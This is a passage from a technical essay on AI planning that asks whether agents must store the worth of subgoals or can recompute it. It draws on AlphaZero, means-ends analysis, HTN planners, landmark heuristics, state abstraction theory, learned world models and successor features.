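AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, applies the same method outside games. It works in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The state is the facts proved so far and the statement still to be proved. An action is a tactic, a step Lean can carry out, such as a substitution or the start of a proof by induction. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a value network that estimates how hard the proof will be to finish. A value near zero means that the proof is almost complete, and a large negative value means that much work is left or that the attempt has reached a dead end. This is the negative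 of a cost-to-go like the delivery robot's. An earlier account, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the reward as one for a correct proof and zero otherwise. The value would then be a chance of success and could not distinguish a short proof from a long one.

Combining search with value estimates makes sense in Lean proofs for the same reasons as in chess. A long proof has too many possible sequences of tactics to try them all, and searching a few steps further can reveal a misjudged step. Lean also checks the finished proof, so a wrong value estimate can waste time but can't make an invalid proof pass.

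Every theorem is a new goal, but AlphaProof doesn't need a new network for each one because its network takes the statement to be proved as input. On hard problems, it also trains further on variations of the problem while trying to solve it. Storing values for a single goal can therefore be worthwhile for an agent if the search for that goal is long enough to reuse them many times.

### What the stored values are attached to

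Chess and Go strongly support part of step 4. The strongest programs have both search and stored value, and improving either one helps even when the other is already very good. This is because the games are so long that the search has to stop long before the end, and the program must then judge the positions where it stops.

The evidence is weaker that agents need to store the worth of each subgoal. The old Stockfish came closest, by giving a fixed number of points for a queen, a rook or a safe king. These points are like the worth the delivery robot attached to its key, since holding a queen is usually a step toward checkmate but sometimes makes no difference. Stockfish's developers replaced them with a network that judges the arrangement of all the pieces, and AlphaZero never used them. Such a network can give a high value to a position in which the player has just sacrificed a queen. The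 largest gains therefore came from storing the worth of whole positions.

These values also apply only to the goal they were learned for. DeepMind used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, and a network trained on chess can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. A network trained on ordinary chess would also steer the search toward the wrong positions in the variant in which players try to lose all their pieces, even though the board and pieces are the same.

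The goal itself is not among the stored values. When AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, it uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's estimate. MuZero's search uses the network's value even at the end of the game, but its training compares that value with the real result. This leaves little room for step 5, in which a means becomes an end.

The value can still be wrong for a while in a way that resembles step 5. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do, although capturing is only a means to controlling more of the board. By 70 hours its games were balanced, with several battles going on at once. Because the training target had always been winning, further games corrected its estimate of what captures were worth.

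## Planners that use subgoals without storing their worth

Stored value makes chess programs stronger, but this doesn't mean every agent with subgoals needs it. Planners in an older tradition derive their subgoals from scratch for each problem and discard them afterwards. These planners are the most direct test of step 4 of the argument.

### Working backward from the goal

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver in 1957. Its method, means-ends analysis, is a loop:

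1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick a difference between them.
2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action's preconditions hold, apply it. If not, make the missing precondition a subgoal and run the loop on that.
4. Repeat until no difference remains.

In the delivery building, the first difference is that the parcel is in the storage room and should be in the laboratory. The robot could remove this difference by carrying the parcel there, but the door is locked. To unlock it, the robot needs the key, which is in the mail room, so it fetches the key. If the door is already open, there is no difference to remove there, and getting the key never becomes a subgoal.

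The program stores a table of which actions reduce which differences. The table records what actions do, so it stays correct when the goal changes. It has no entry for the worth of having the key.

Goal regression makes the same derivation exact. Let $G$ be the set of conditions that must hold at the end, and let $a$ be an action that makes at least one of them true and none of them false. The conditions that must hold just before $a$ are

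$$\text{regress}(G,a) = \big(G \setminus \text{add}(a)\big) \cup \text{pre}(a),$$

where $\text{add}(a)$ is what the action makes true and $\text{pre}(a)$ is its preconditions. If the goal is "parcel in the laboratory" and the last action is putting the parcel down there, the robot must first be in the laboratory and hold the parcel. Regressing through the step across the threshold gives "robot outside the door, parcel in hand, door unlocked". Regressing through unlocking replaces "door unlocked" with "key in hand". The planner stops when every condition on its list already holds.

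Working backward limits the search to relevant actions. In a building with ten portable objects, a forward search tries picking up each one, while a backward search skips the eight that have nothing to do with the parcel or the door. But often several actions could make a condition true, so the backward search still branches and can grow exponentially.

### Subgoals that interfere

Means-ends analysis works well on the delivery because the robot can reach one subgoal and keep it while it pursues the next. The Sussman anomaly, a three-block problem named after Gerald Sussman, lacks this property. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A robot arm can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The shortest solution takes three moves, with C going to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

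A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other can't find this solution. If it begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and A onto B, then has to take A off again to put B onto C. This takes five moves in all. If it begins with "B on C", it needs seven.

Storing a single worth for each subgoal would not fix this, because the worth of "B on C" depends on the state. Putting B on C at the start raises the number of moves remaining from three to four, but once C is on the table, the same move lowers it from two to one.

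Regression handles the problem if the planner regresses both goals together. The last move must be A onto B, because B can't be moved onto C once A is on top of it. Before that move, B must be on C and A must be clear. The second move must therefore put B onto C, because C can't be moved off A while B is on top of C. So C leaves A first. The planner finds the right order without any estimate, but it has to check every candidate action against the whole list of conditions. In the worst case, this checking becomes a full search.

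### What subgoals and abstraction save

Korf overcame the same difficulty on the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube with stored macro-actions. Such a solver needs to store at most 81 move sequences. With one corner held still as a reference, the next corner can be in any of seven places and three orientations, which gives 21 cases. The following corners have 18, 15, 12, 9 and 6 cases, and the last one is then right automatically. Each case needs one sequence that puts its corner in the right place and orientation and leaves the earlier corners as they were. Together, these sequences solve all 3,674,160 arrangements without search or the stored worth of any subgoal, though rarely by the shortest route.

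Korf (1987) analysed how subgoals, macro-actions and abstraction each reduce search. With subgoals, the work depends mainly on the longest stretch between one subgoal and the next, as in the earlier example where three layers of candidate places replaced a trillion nodes with 61,000. Abstraction also supplies the subgoals. The planner first solves a simplified problem that leaves out some conditions, then uses the steps of that solution as subgoals in a more detailed version. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (Montgomery and Durfee, 1993) reports that both Korf's analysis and a later one by Knoblock found that abstraction can reduce search from exponential to linear. Knoblock's paper, *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991), also reports experiments in a domain that meets all the assumptions of his analysis and in others that do not.

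The derivation is short. Suppose that each step of an abstract plan leaves a gap which takes about $k$ more detailed steps to fill, and that there are $n$ levels of detail. The finished plan has $\ell = k^n$ steps. The planner fills one gap at the top level, $k$ at the next and so on, and each gap costs a search of $b^k$ nodes, so the total is

$$b^k\,(1 + k + \dots + k^{n-1}) = b^k\,\frac{k^n-1}{k-1}.$$

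With ten options at each step, three steps between subgoals and three levels, the planner examines 13,000 nodes to find a 27-step plan. With a fourth level, it examines 40,000 nodes to find an 81-step plan. Plain search would need to examine $10^{81}$ nodes to find a plan that long.

Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, set out what this result takes for granted:

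1. Every gap takes about the same small number of steps to fill, at every level.
2. The planner can fill each gap without regard to the others.
3. The problem has a solution.
4. Every detailed solution has a matching abstract one, so simplifying never hides an answer.
5. The planner can fill in every abstract plan without going back to look for another.

The number of levels also has to grow with the length of the plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a planner can give each disc its own level, but Bacchus and Yang note that the blocks world has no such obvious set of levels. If the number of levels stays at three, a plan of 1,000 steps has gaps of ten steps, and the planner must search ten billion nodes per gap instead of a thousand. The search then grows exponentially again, though in the cube root of the plan's length.

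The second assumption matters most when subgoals interfere. If three gaps of three steps affect one another, the planner has to search for all nine steps at once, which takes a billion nodes instead of 3,000. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* states that such assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general. *Abstracting the tower of hanoi* finds that abstraction saves an exponential amount of search compared with covering the whole space, and that the benefit depends largely on how much of the space the planner would have explored without abstraction.

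### When an abstract plan cannot be filled in

Suppose the laboratory has a front and a back door, and the abstract problem leaves out locks. The planner sends the robot through the front door because it is nearer. In the detailed problem, the only key to the front door is inside the laboratory. Adding steps cannot fix that plan, so the planner has to return to the abstract level and try the back door.

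Planning researchers call the absence of such dead ends the downward refinement property. Bacchus and Yang modelled what happens without it. In their model, each abstract plan has $B$ possible refinements at the next level, and each of those is refinable with probability $p$. If $p$ is 1, the linear result holds. If $p$ is below $1/B$, it nearly holds, because bad plans fail after a level or two. In between, a bad plan can be refined through many levels before it fails.

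With ten refinements per plan and an even chance for each, their formulas put the expected work for the 81-step plan at about 925,000 nodes instead of 40,000. Each tripling of the plan's length then multiplies the work by about 15 instead of 3. The work therefore grows with roughly the 2.5th power of the length, which is far slower than exponential growth. Dead ends alone add much less work than gaps that interfere.

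The model also implies that, for a given set of probabilities, a hierarchy usually performs better if plans become more likely to succeed as they gain detail, because failures then happen earlier and waste less work. In experiments with two older planners, abstraction made search more efficient only where the planner could refine most abstract plans, and elsewhere it sometimes made search slower.

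Someone still has to decide what to leave out, and Knoblock objected that designers did this by hand. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) describes ALPINE, a program that does it automatically. ALPINE works out from a problem's definition which conditions can affect which others, then sorts them into levels so that filling in details never undoes what a higher level has established. It builds a new hierarchy for each problem, in 0.3 to 4.5 seconds of computing time. It can treat doors as a detail when the task is to move boxes between rooms, but it places them higher when the task is to close a particular door, because the robot may have to plan a route to that door. ALPINE's ordering does not guarantee that a given abstract plan can be filled in, but on large sets of problems it led to shorter solutions with much less search.

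Knoblock also compared ALPINE with the control rules that PRODIGY had learned from experience. The time spent matching those rules had led to the utility problem. ALPINE's recomputed hierarchies did about as well as the learned rules, and the two together did better than either alone, so storage was useful here but not necessary.

### Methods that people write

Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) begin with a task to carry out instead of a state to reach. A task is either primitive, meaning that one action performs it, or compound, in which case the planner needs a method, a recipe that splits it into smaller tasks under stated conditions. For the delivery robot, three compound tasks are enough:

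- "Deliver the parcel" splits into "get the parcel", "open the door" and "carry it in".
- "Get X" needs nothing if the robot already holds X. Otherwise it splits into walking to where X is and picking it up.
- "Open the door" needs nothing if the door is unlocked. If it is locked, the task splits into "get the key", walking to the door and unlocking it.

To plan the delivery, the planner first expands "get the parcel" into a walk to the storage room and a pick-up, since the robot's hands are empty. The door is locked, so the planner uses the longer form of "open the door", which includes "get the key". That step becomes a walk to the mail room and another pick-up. The robot then walks to the door, unlocks it, walks in and puts the parcel down. The plan has eight room-level actions, and the planner did not need to search because the current state determined every choice of method. If the door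 were unlocked, the same methods would produce a plan without the key.

The planner stores a lot of knowledge, all of it written by a person. This knowledge covers how to open a door and when that takes a key, but it includes no figure for how good the key is. It can also be wrong. If the author had never seen the door unlocked and wrote the third method without its condition, the robot would fetch the key for an open door, just like the robot with an out-of-date stored worth. A method can include the condition on which a subgoal depends, which a single number cannot, but somebody has to write the condition down.

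The best-known planner of this kind is SHOP2 (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003). It plans steps in the order the robot will carry them out, so it always has the exact state when it checks a method's conditions. SHOP2 won one of the top four awards at the 2002 International Planning Competition, using methods its developers had written for the competition's domains. Such planners were called "hand-tailored" for this reason, according to *Applications of SHOP and SHOP2*. SHOP2's success is evidence of how much planning good methods save, but it is weaker evidence on whether an agent could find such methods itself.

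In the worst case, methods make planning harder. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) shows that the difficulty varies with the form of the methods and that, in general, no algorithm can decide whether an HTN problem has a solution. The proof uses two grammars, sets of rules that generate strings of letters. One task generates a string from the first grammar, another generates a string from the second, and the actions' preconditions force the two strings to match letter by letter. A plan exists only if the grammars share a string, and no algorithm can decide that for every pair of grammars. This result depends on combining methods that call themselves with tasks that may interleave. The planner also has to find a plan that the methods allow, which can be harder than finding any plan that reaches the goal.

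*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that HTN planning becomes decidable if the planner may add actions that no method calls for. If every method puts its tasks in a strict order, exponential time is enough. *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* (2026) proves that dropping all ordering lowers the complexity to PSPACE, the same as ordinary planning. Planning is still hard in the worst case under all of these changes, so methods save computation only when the person who writes them knows the domain.

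### Subgoals that a program finds for itself

A landmark is a condition that must hold at some point in every solution of a problem. A planner can find landmarks by working backward from the goal, which is itself a landmark. Any precondition shared by every action that could bring about a landmark is also a landmark. When the laboratory is locked and the robot starts in the corridor, this method finds eight landmarks: the parcel in the laboratory, the parcel in hand, the key in hand, the door unlocked, and the robot in the mail room, in the storage room, outside the laboratory door and inside the laboratory. If the door starts unlocked, holding the key is not a landmark.

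The LAMA planner (Richter and Westphal, *The LAMA Planner*, 2010) uses the number of landmarks still to be reached as a heuristic. The count is eight at the start of the delivery and falls as the robot makes progress. A plain count would reward the robot arm for putting B on C too early, so LAMA also works out an order among the landmarks. LAMA won the 2008 competition track for planners that look for good plans without having to prove them optimal (*LAMA 2008 and 2011*, 2011). Richter and Westphal found that landmarks improved performance but including action costs in the estimates did not, and that in some domains a search that ignored cost solved far more problems.

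A landmark count gives each subgoal a worth, since reaching one lowers the estimate by one. The program computes that worth from the current problem and discards it at the end, so nothing carries over to the next problem. Later planners have relied even more heavily on landmarks. *DALAI* (Büchner, Christen and colleagues, 2023) describes one that uses them without complementary techniques.

Some planners have no estimate of how far away the goal is, not even a count. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* describes one such search, which spreads out from the start in all directions but discards any state that contains no new combination of facts. The number of facts a combination has to include depends on the problem and is called the problem's width. In the delivery building with ten portable objects, combinations of three facts are enough (door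 unlocked, parcel in hand, robot in a given place). There are 373,230 such combinations, so the search keeps at most that many states out of more than three trillion.

Lipovetzky and Geffner show that many standard planning domains have a small width when the goal is a single fact. For goals with several parts, their planner reaches one part at a time, using the same blind search to choose the part and to reach it. This planner competed well with one guided by the leading heuristics of its time. The result is strong evidence against the second half of step 4, because the planner uses subgoals but stores no estimate of any kind. However, the standard domains may be unusually easy. Bonet and Geffner (2023) remark in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* that there was still no good explanation of why so many of them have a small width.

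### Estimates and methods from learning

In the hierarchical tracks of recent planning competitions, planners given the same methods compete on speed and quality. In 2020, the strongest were "lifted" planners, which work with general rules such as "the robot can pick up any object in its room". By 2023, "ground" planners, which first write out every concrete action, did best in most domains using well-informed heuristics. IPC (2023) lists PandaDealer-agile-lama among the winners in the track where tasks come in a fixed order. In the track with flexible ordering, Wu, Lin and colleagues won two categories with a preprocessor that turns each problem into one with a fixed order and passes it to an existing planner. So even planners given good methods benefit from estimating the remaining distance, but many of them compute that estimate afresh from the problem.

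It is unclear whether learned estimates do better than fresh ones. Höller (2026), in *Learning Heuristic Functions for HTN Planning*, trained heuristics for a lifted planner that was competitive with other lifted planners, but ground planners solved more problems. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had nine language models write heuristics as programs for seven domains. A setup fixed in advance solved more problems than either of two general-purpose heuristics in the same planner, and the best of the written heuristics examined fewer nodes on most problems. Choosing the best model for each problem afterwards only matched PANDA, an established planner. Both kinds of heuristic are forms of amortization, but they evaluate whole states, and the methods supply the subgoals.

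Language models can also supply the methods. *ChatHTN* (2025) describes a planner that sends a task to ChatGPT when none of its own methods fits, inserts the decomposition it receives, and checks that the resulting plan achieves the task. In *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), the planner also generalizes each decomposition into a method, so it can handle similar tasks later without calling the model again. It reuses the subgoals it has found but still stores no worth for any of them. Writing a complete planning model is harder, and *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) found that language models produced valid hierarchical models much less often than valid ordinary planning models.

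### Where recomputed subgoals run out

These planners are counterexamples to the claim that an agent with subgoals needs to store their worth, at least in worlds whose rules it fully knows. They do not show that recomputing that worth is always better than storing it. An agent that makes the same delivery every day repeats the same derivation every day, which by the earlier count can take up to twenty times as many searches as necessary.

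Interactions between subgoals limit these planners more severely, though a correct store of worth would have to account for the same combinations. An approximate value for whole positions, like AlphaZero's, can work there because a network can evaluate the combination in one pass. No planner of this kind has an equivalent for a game as long as chess.

Like the puzzle solvers, these programs start from a complete description of what their actions do. A robot that has not learned that the key opens the door can remember that deliveries went well on days it carried the key, but it cannot work out that getting the key is a subgoal.

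## Better world models and state abstraction as substitutes

The strongest reply to the case for stored worth starts from the fact that an agent can learn what its actions do. If it learns an accurate world model that contains only the facts that matter for the task, it may have to consider many orders of magnitude fewer situations than $b^d$. It can then work out the worth of the key afresh on every delivery, so nothing goes out of date when somebody unlocks the door. On this view, planning requires exponentially more computation because problems are described badly, and agents become more capable largely by describing them better.

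The office robot with 400 states shows how large the saving can be. Boutilier and colleagues describe its situation partly with four yes-or-no facts, two about mail and two about coffee. If the robot's only job is to bring coffee, it can ignore the mail facts and the tidiness of the laboratory, which leaves only 20 states. It would still have 20 if the description also included facts about other people's offices and the robot ignored them. Each irrelevant yes-or-no fact that it drops halves the number of states, so the saving is exponential in the number of dropped facts, and the robot doesn't have to estimate what anything is worth to achieve it.

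However, a robot that does all three jobs and must decide which to do first needs all 400 states. Abstraction therefore answers step 2 of the argument only when each decision involves few of the facts.

### Which states to treat as the same

A state abstraction assigns every state to a group, and the agent plans as if each group were a single state. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted such abstractions into five types in 2006. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates them from finest to coarsest. Two states may share a group only if:

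1. every action earns the same reward in both states and has the same chance of leading to each group;
2. every action has the same value in both states, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards;
3. every action has the same value in both states if the agent acts optimally afterwards;
4. the best action and its value are the same in both states;
5. the best action is the same in both states.

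The first type, model irrelevance, is closely related to a property called bisimulation. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* explains that model irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the reverse, so bisimulation can merge more states.

For example, when the delivery robot is in room A with the parcel, it needs four more steps if it goes east and six if it first goes west. The table compares four other states with this one.

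| State | Steps if it goes east | Steps if it goes west | Types that can merge it with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, with a lamp on in an unused office | 4 | 6 | all five |
| Room B, whose west door leads to another part of the building | 4 | 6 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Room C, where a wrong turn costs more | 4 | 10 | 4 and 5 |
| Room D, farther from the laboratory | 9 | 11 | 5 |

The robot can check the first condition using only its model and the rewards. For example, it can ignore the lamp because no action's outcome depends on it. The third and fourth conditions compare the numbers in the table, which planning was supposed to find. The robot can't form these groups until it or its designers have estimated those numbers, so the groups are another way of storing worth. Groups formed under the fifth condition store choices in the same way. These coarser groups also apply to only one destination,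 since delivering to another room would change the numbers.

The first four types always preserve an optimal policy, but the fifth may not. If the robot merges rooms A and D and treats them as equally likely, its model puts the merged room 6.5 steps from the goal. Room E is five steps from the goal. If the robot is one step from both A and E, going through A takes five steps and going through E takes six. The merged model estimates 7.5 steps through A and six through E, so the robot takes the longer route through E.

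Exact merging has little to offer where no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out. They study approximate abstraction instead. One approximate version of the third type merges states if their action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If rewards are at most 1 a step, the loss from doing this is at most

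$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To guarantee a loss of no more than a tenth of the largest possible total reward, $\varepsilon$ can be 0.005 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, which corresponds to a horizon of about ten steps. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, for a horizon of about a hundred steps, it can be only 0.0005. The guarantee therefore allows less merging on longer tasks, which is where the agent needs it most.

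Finding the abstraction that merges the most states is itself NP-hard, but an agent may be able to do some of this work once and reuse the result. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) gives an algorithm for transferring an abstraction to new tasks. The agent then stores a list of distinctions it can ignore. If the list comes from the first type of abstraction, it doesn't include the worth of any subgoal.

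Agents built on language models face a similar choice about what to ignore. Such an agent usually rereads its whole history of observations and actions before each step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the history with a short summary that a small program updates after every step. A language model proposed and combined candidate programs, and the search favoured those that shortened the text while keeping the agent's success rate close to its original level. In two text-based simulations, the resulting programs cut the amount the agent read by up to 71 per cent on household tasks (ALFWorld) and up to 57 per cent on science tasks (ScienceWorld). Over ten families of tasks, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3.

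This criterion is looser than any of the five types, because the summary only has to preserve how often the agent succeeds. The programs contain rules for what to keep but no explicit estimate of worth. They reduce the computation per step but not the number of steps or the options at each step, so they do not reduce $b^d$.

### How far ahead a learned model is useful

Learned models contain errors, and these limit how far ahead it is useful to plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the discount factor that measures an agent's real performance, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from the one its planner uses, $\gamma$. A lower $\gamma$ means a shorter planning horizon. The agent observes the result of every action in every state $n$ times, builds a model from those observations and follows the policy that is best in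 the model. If the rewards are known and at most $R_{\max}$ a step, its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best for the given rewards if the effects of actions were unknown.

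The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it shrinks as $\gamma$ rises toward $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$ and no ties, only one policy can be best, the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state. In a world with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be best when $\gamma$ is close to 1. A planner with few observations and many candidate policies is likely to overfit, picking a policy that looks good only because of errors in the model. More observations shrink the second term, so the best planning horizon becomes longer.

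Jiang and colleagues confirmed this in 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. On average, the best $\gamma$ for planning was always well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern when planning with an exact model and a sampled search tree in RockSample, a task in which a robot explores a map of rocks without knowing which are valuable. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and that depth increased as they raised the number of sampled runs from 5,000 to 100,000.

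A poor model can limit useful planning before computing power does, and improving the model makes deeper search useful. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, its ten-step predictions are entirely right about 60 per cent of the time. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time is about as reliable over 50 steps. With three options at each step, an exhaustive search over ten steps covers 59,049 sequences, and one over 50 steps covers about $7 \times 10^{23}$. The better model would have to cut the effective branching factor from 3 to about 1.25 to keep the 50-step search as small as the ten-step one. Improving a model can therefore increase the amount of useful search, even though each wrong branch it eliminates reduces the computation needed.

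Agents that plan with recent learned models still use short horizons. The agent in *HaM-World* (2026) uses a learned model to plan, usually six steps ahead, by sampling action sequences, keeping the most promising and sampling again near them. The paper tests a range of horizons on four control tasks without retraining the model, and the best was always between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the agent scored higher than at six on only one task. On the other three, its score fell by 8.8 to 85.8 per cent, while planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

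The planner drew a fixed number of samples, so planning time rose only roughly in proportion to the horizon. At 20 steps, those samples cover a much smaller share of the possible sequences, which may explain part of the loss. *HaM-World* emphasizes the model's compounding errors.

Two well-known agents in the same comparison, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, have models good enough to plan with but still rely on stored values or choices to make up for limited planning. TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead in its standard configuration and adds a learned value for whatever follows. DreamerV3 uses its model during training to learn a policy, then acts from that policy without planning.

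An agent can also vary its planning horizon by situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more reliable. Policy learning was considerably more efficient than with the baselines. The method allocates computation better, but it doesn't change how fast the computation grows with depth where the agent plans deeply.

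### Tasks that need little lookahead

Planning only a short way ahead is sometimes enough even when the model is exact. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit how much an agent loses by planning less far ahead than the task requires. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured how much lookahead common benchmark tasks need.

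They based the measurement on a simple algorithm called GORP, which chooses a sequence of actions one at a time:

1. Play the actions chosen so far.
2. Try every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions. After each one, act at random until the episode ends.
3. Repeat this $m$ times for each sequence and average the total rewards.
4. Choose the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then start again for the next step.

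With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2A^k m$ steps of play. Writing $m$ as a power of $A$ turns this into

$$T^2 A^H, \qquad H = k + \log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest such $H$ that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. In the worst case, any method needs about $T A^T/2$ steps, so a task with an effective horizon far below $T$ is far easier than the worst case for its length.

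If the agent earns a reward for every correct action, the effective horizon barely depends on $T$. It stays short even if all the rewards arrive at the end of the episode, because the random play in step 2 still reveals which first actions lead to more reward. If only one complete sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as $T$, and planning effort still grows exponentially with $T$.

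Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen (another set of games) and MiniGrid (small grid worlds). In 104 of them, the agent could find the best policy by looking one step ahead and choosing the action with the highest average reward under random play afterwards. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, found the best policy within five million steps on 80 of those 104 tasks, but on only 15 of the other 51. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, so by the formula GORP needs at most about 184 million steps, compared with a worst case of about $10^{25}$.

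This is the best evidence for the reply, because the agent stores no values and uses random play to recompute the worth of each option. The exponent itself is smaller on such tasks. But the tasks are popular benchmarks with horizons of 10 to 200 steps, some of them shortened to limit the number of states. They contain no chance events, and the measure doesn't account for what an agent can carry over from one state to similar ones. Recomputing worth through random play fails in the Tightrope game, where random play almost never reaches the only reward. A delivery task that gives no reward until the parcel arrives can be closer to Tightrope than to Freeway.

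### Fewer, longer steps

Macro-actions shorten the path instead, but when some of the state is hidden, the planner still has to branch on every observation. In the earlier example with four actions, three observations and ten steps, the search tree had about 62 billion leaves. With twenty macro-actions of five steps each, the planner considers only 400 action sequences, but each one can lead to $3^{10}$ combinations of observations, so about 24 million leaves remain.

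He and colleagues mainly contribute a way to avoid listing those combinations. For problems with a suitable mathematical structure, their algorithm calculates the distribution of beliefs that a macro-action can produce over all the observations the agent might receive. If the planner drew ten beliefs from this distribution after each macro-action, instead of following all 243 observation sequences, the ten-step tree would have $(20 \times 10)^2$, or 40,000, leaves. Each additional macro-action multiplies the number of leaves by 200, or about 2.9 per step, down from 12, so growth is still exponential but much slower.

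He et al. tested the algorithm on two very large simulated problems, a variant of RockSample and a target-monitoring task, and used it to make a real helicopter watch several ground vehicles. To check that their choice of macro-actions didn't explain the results, they also gave macro-actions to competing planners, and their algorithm still performed better. The algorithm carries out only the first step of the chosen macro-action before planning again, so a poorly fitting macro-action does less harm. A human expert supplied the macro-actions for these tests. The same researchers developed another program that builds macro-actions automatically by aiming at subgoals, but they tested it on smaller problems. Both programs store macro-actions, and the planner recalculates how good each one is.

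Hierarchy can also save computation when parts of a problem repeat. In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) study problems made up of smaller ones with a common structure. They prove an upper limit on the reward an agent loses while learning if it uses this repetition, and give conditions under which planning with macro-actions based on the repeated structure is close to optimal and computationally efficient.

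For example, in a building with 100 rooms in five layouts and four doors per room, a robot can work out how to reach each door once for each layout, which means solving 20 small problems instead of 400. It then plans over doors instead of single steps. It stores how long it takes to cross each room and can reuse those times for any destination. If all 100 rooms are different, it has to solve all 400 small problems.

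A hierarchical world model combines this idea with learned prediction. One model predicts single steps, and a coarser one predicts the result of several steps at once. If the coarse model could predict eight steps at a time with 95 per cent reliability, ten predictions would reach 80 steps ahead with a 60 per cent chance of being right. An equally reliable single-step model has the same chance after only ten steps. The search would also have ten levels instead of 80. This works only if the agent can learn a coarse model that accurate and has few enough options at each coarse step.

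Director (Hafner et al., 2022) learns a world model. Every eight steps, one network sets a goal in the model's internal representation, and another learns to reach it. Each network learns with the help of a critic that estimates value. Director stores value too, so it does not show that hierarchy and a learned model can replace stored value.

### Models that predict only what affects value

A world model does not have to predict everything the agent sees. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, but its training does not require it to reproduce the board or the screen. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm et al., 2020) makes this idea precise. Given a set of policies and a set of value functions, it defines a model as value-equivalent to the real world if, for every policy and value function in those sets, one step of updating the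 values gives the same result in the model as in the world. Many models can satisfy this for small sets, but fewer do as the sets grow, until only a model that describes the world perfectly remains.

A delivery model that is value-equivalent for one delivery could therefore leave out the coffee, the mail and the lamp, and searching it could take little computation. But the same model might be useless for bringing coffee. *What model does MuZero learn?*, by Frans Oliehoek and co-authors, examined how far this problem affects MuZero and found that its model could not reliably evaluate policies that differed from those it had met in training. This limited how much further planning could improve the agent's play. MuZero's search still helps in the situations for which it trained, as its results in Go show. But such a model cannot recompute a subgoal's worth for an arbitrary goal, because training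 has built the old goal's values into it, so it mainly moves stored value from a table into the model's predictions.

### Storing where behaviour leads

Successor features keep a policy's effects separate from their value. They extend an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993, and André Barreto and co-authors developed them for transfer between tasks in 2017. The method assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as parcels delivered and steps taken. For a policy $\pi$, the agent stores the expected total of each feature from a state onward, discounted in the same way as future rewards:

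$$\psi^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t\Big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = \psi^\pi(s)\cdot w.$$

Here $\phi_t$ lists the features at step $t$, and $w$ lists what each is worth. Multiplying the two gives the policy's value. When the rewards change, the agent replaces $w$ and multiplies again, without searching.

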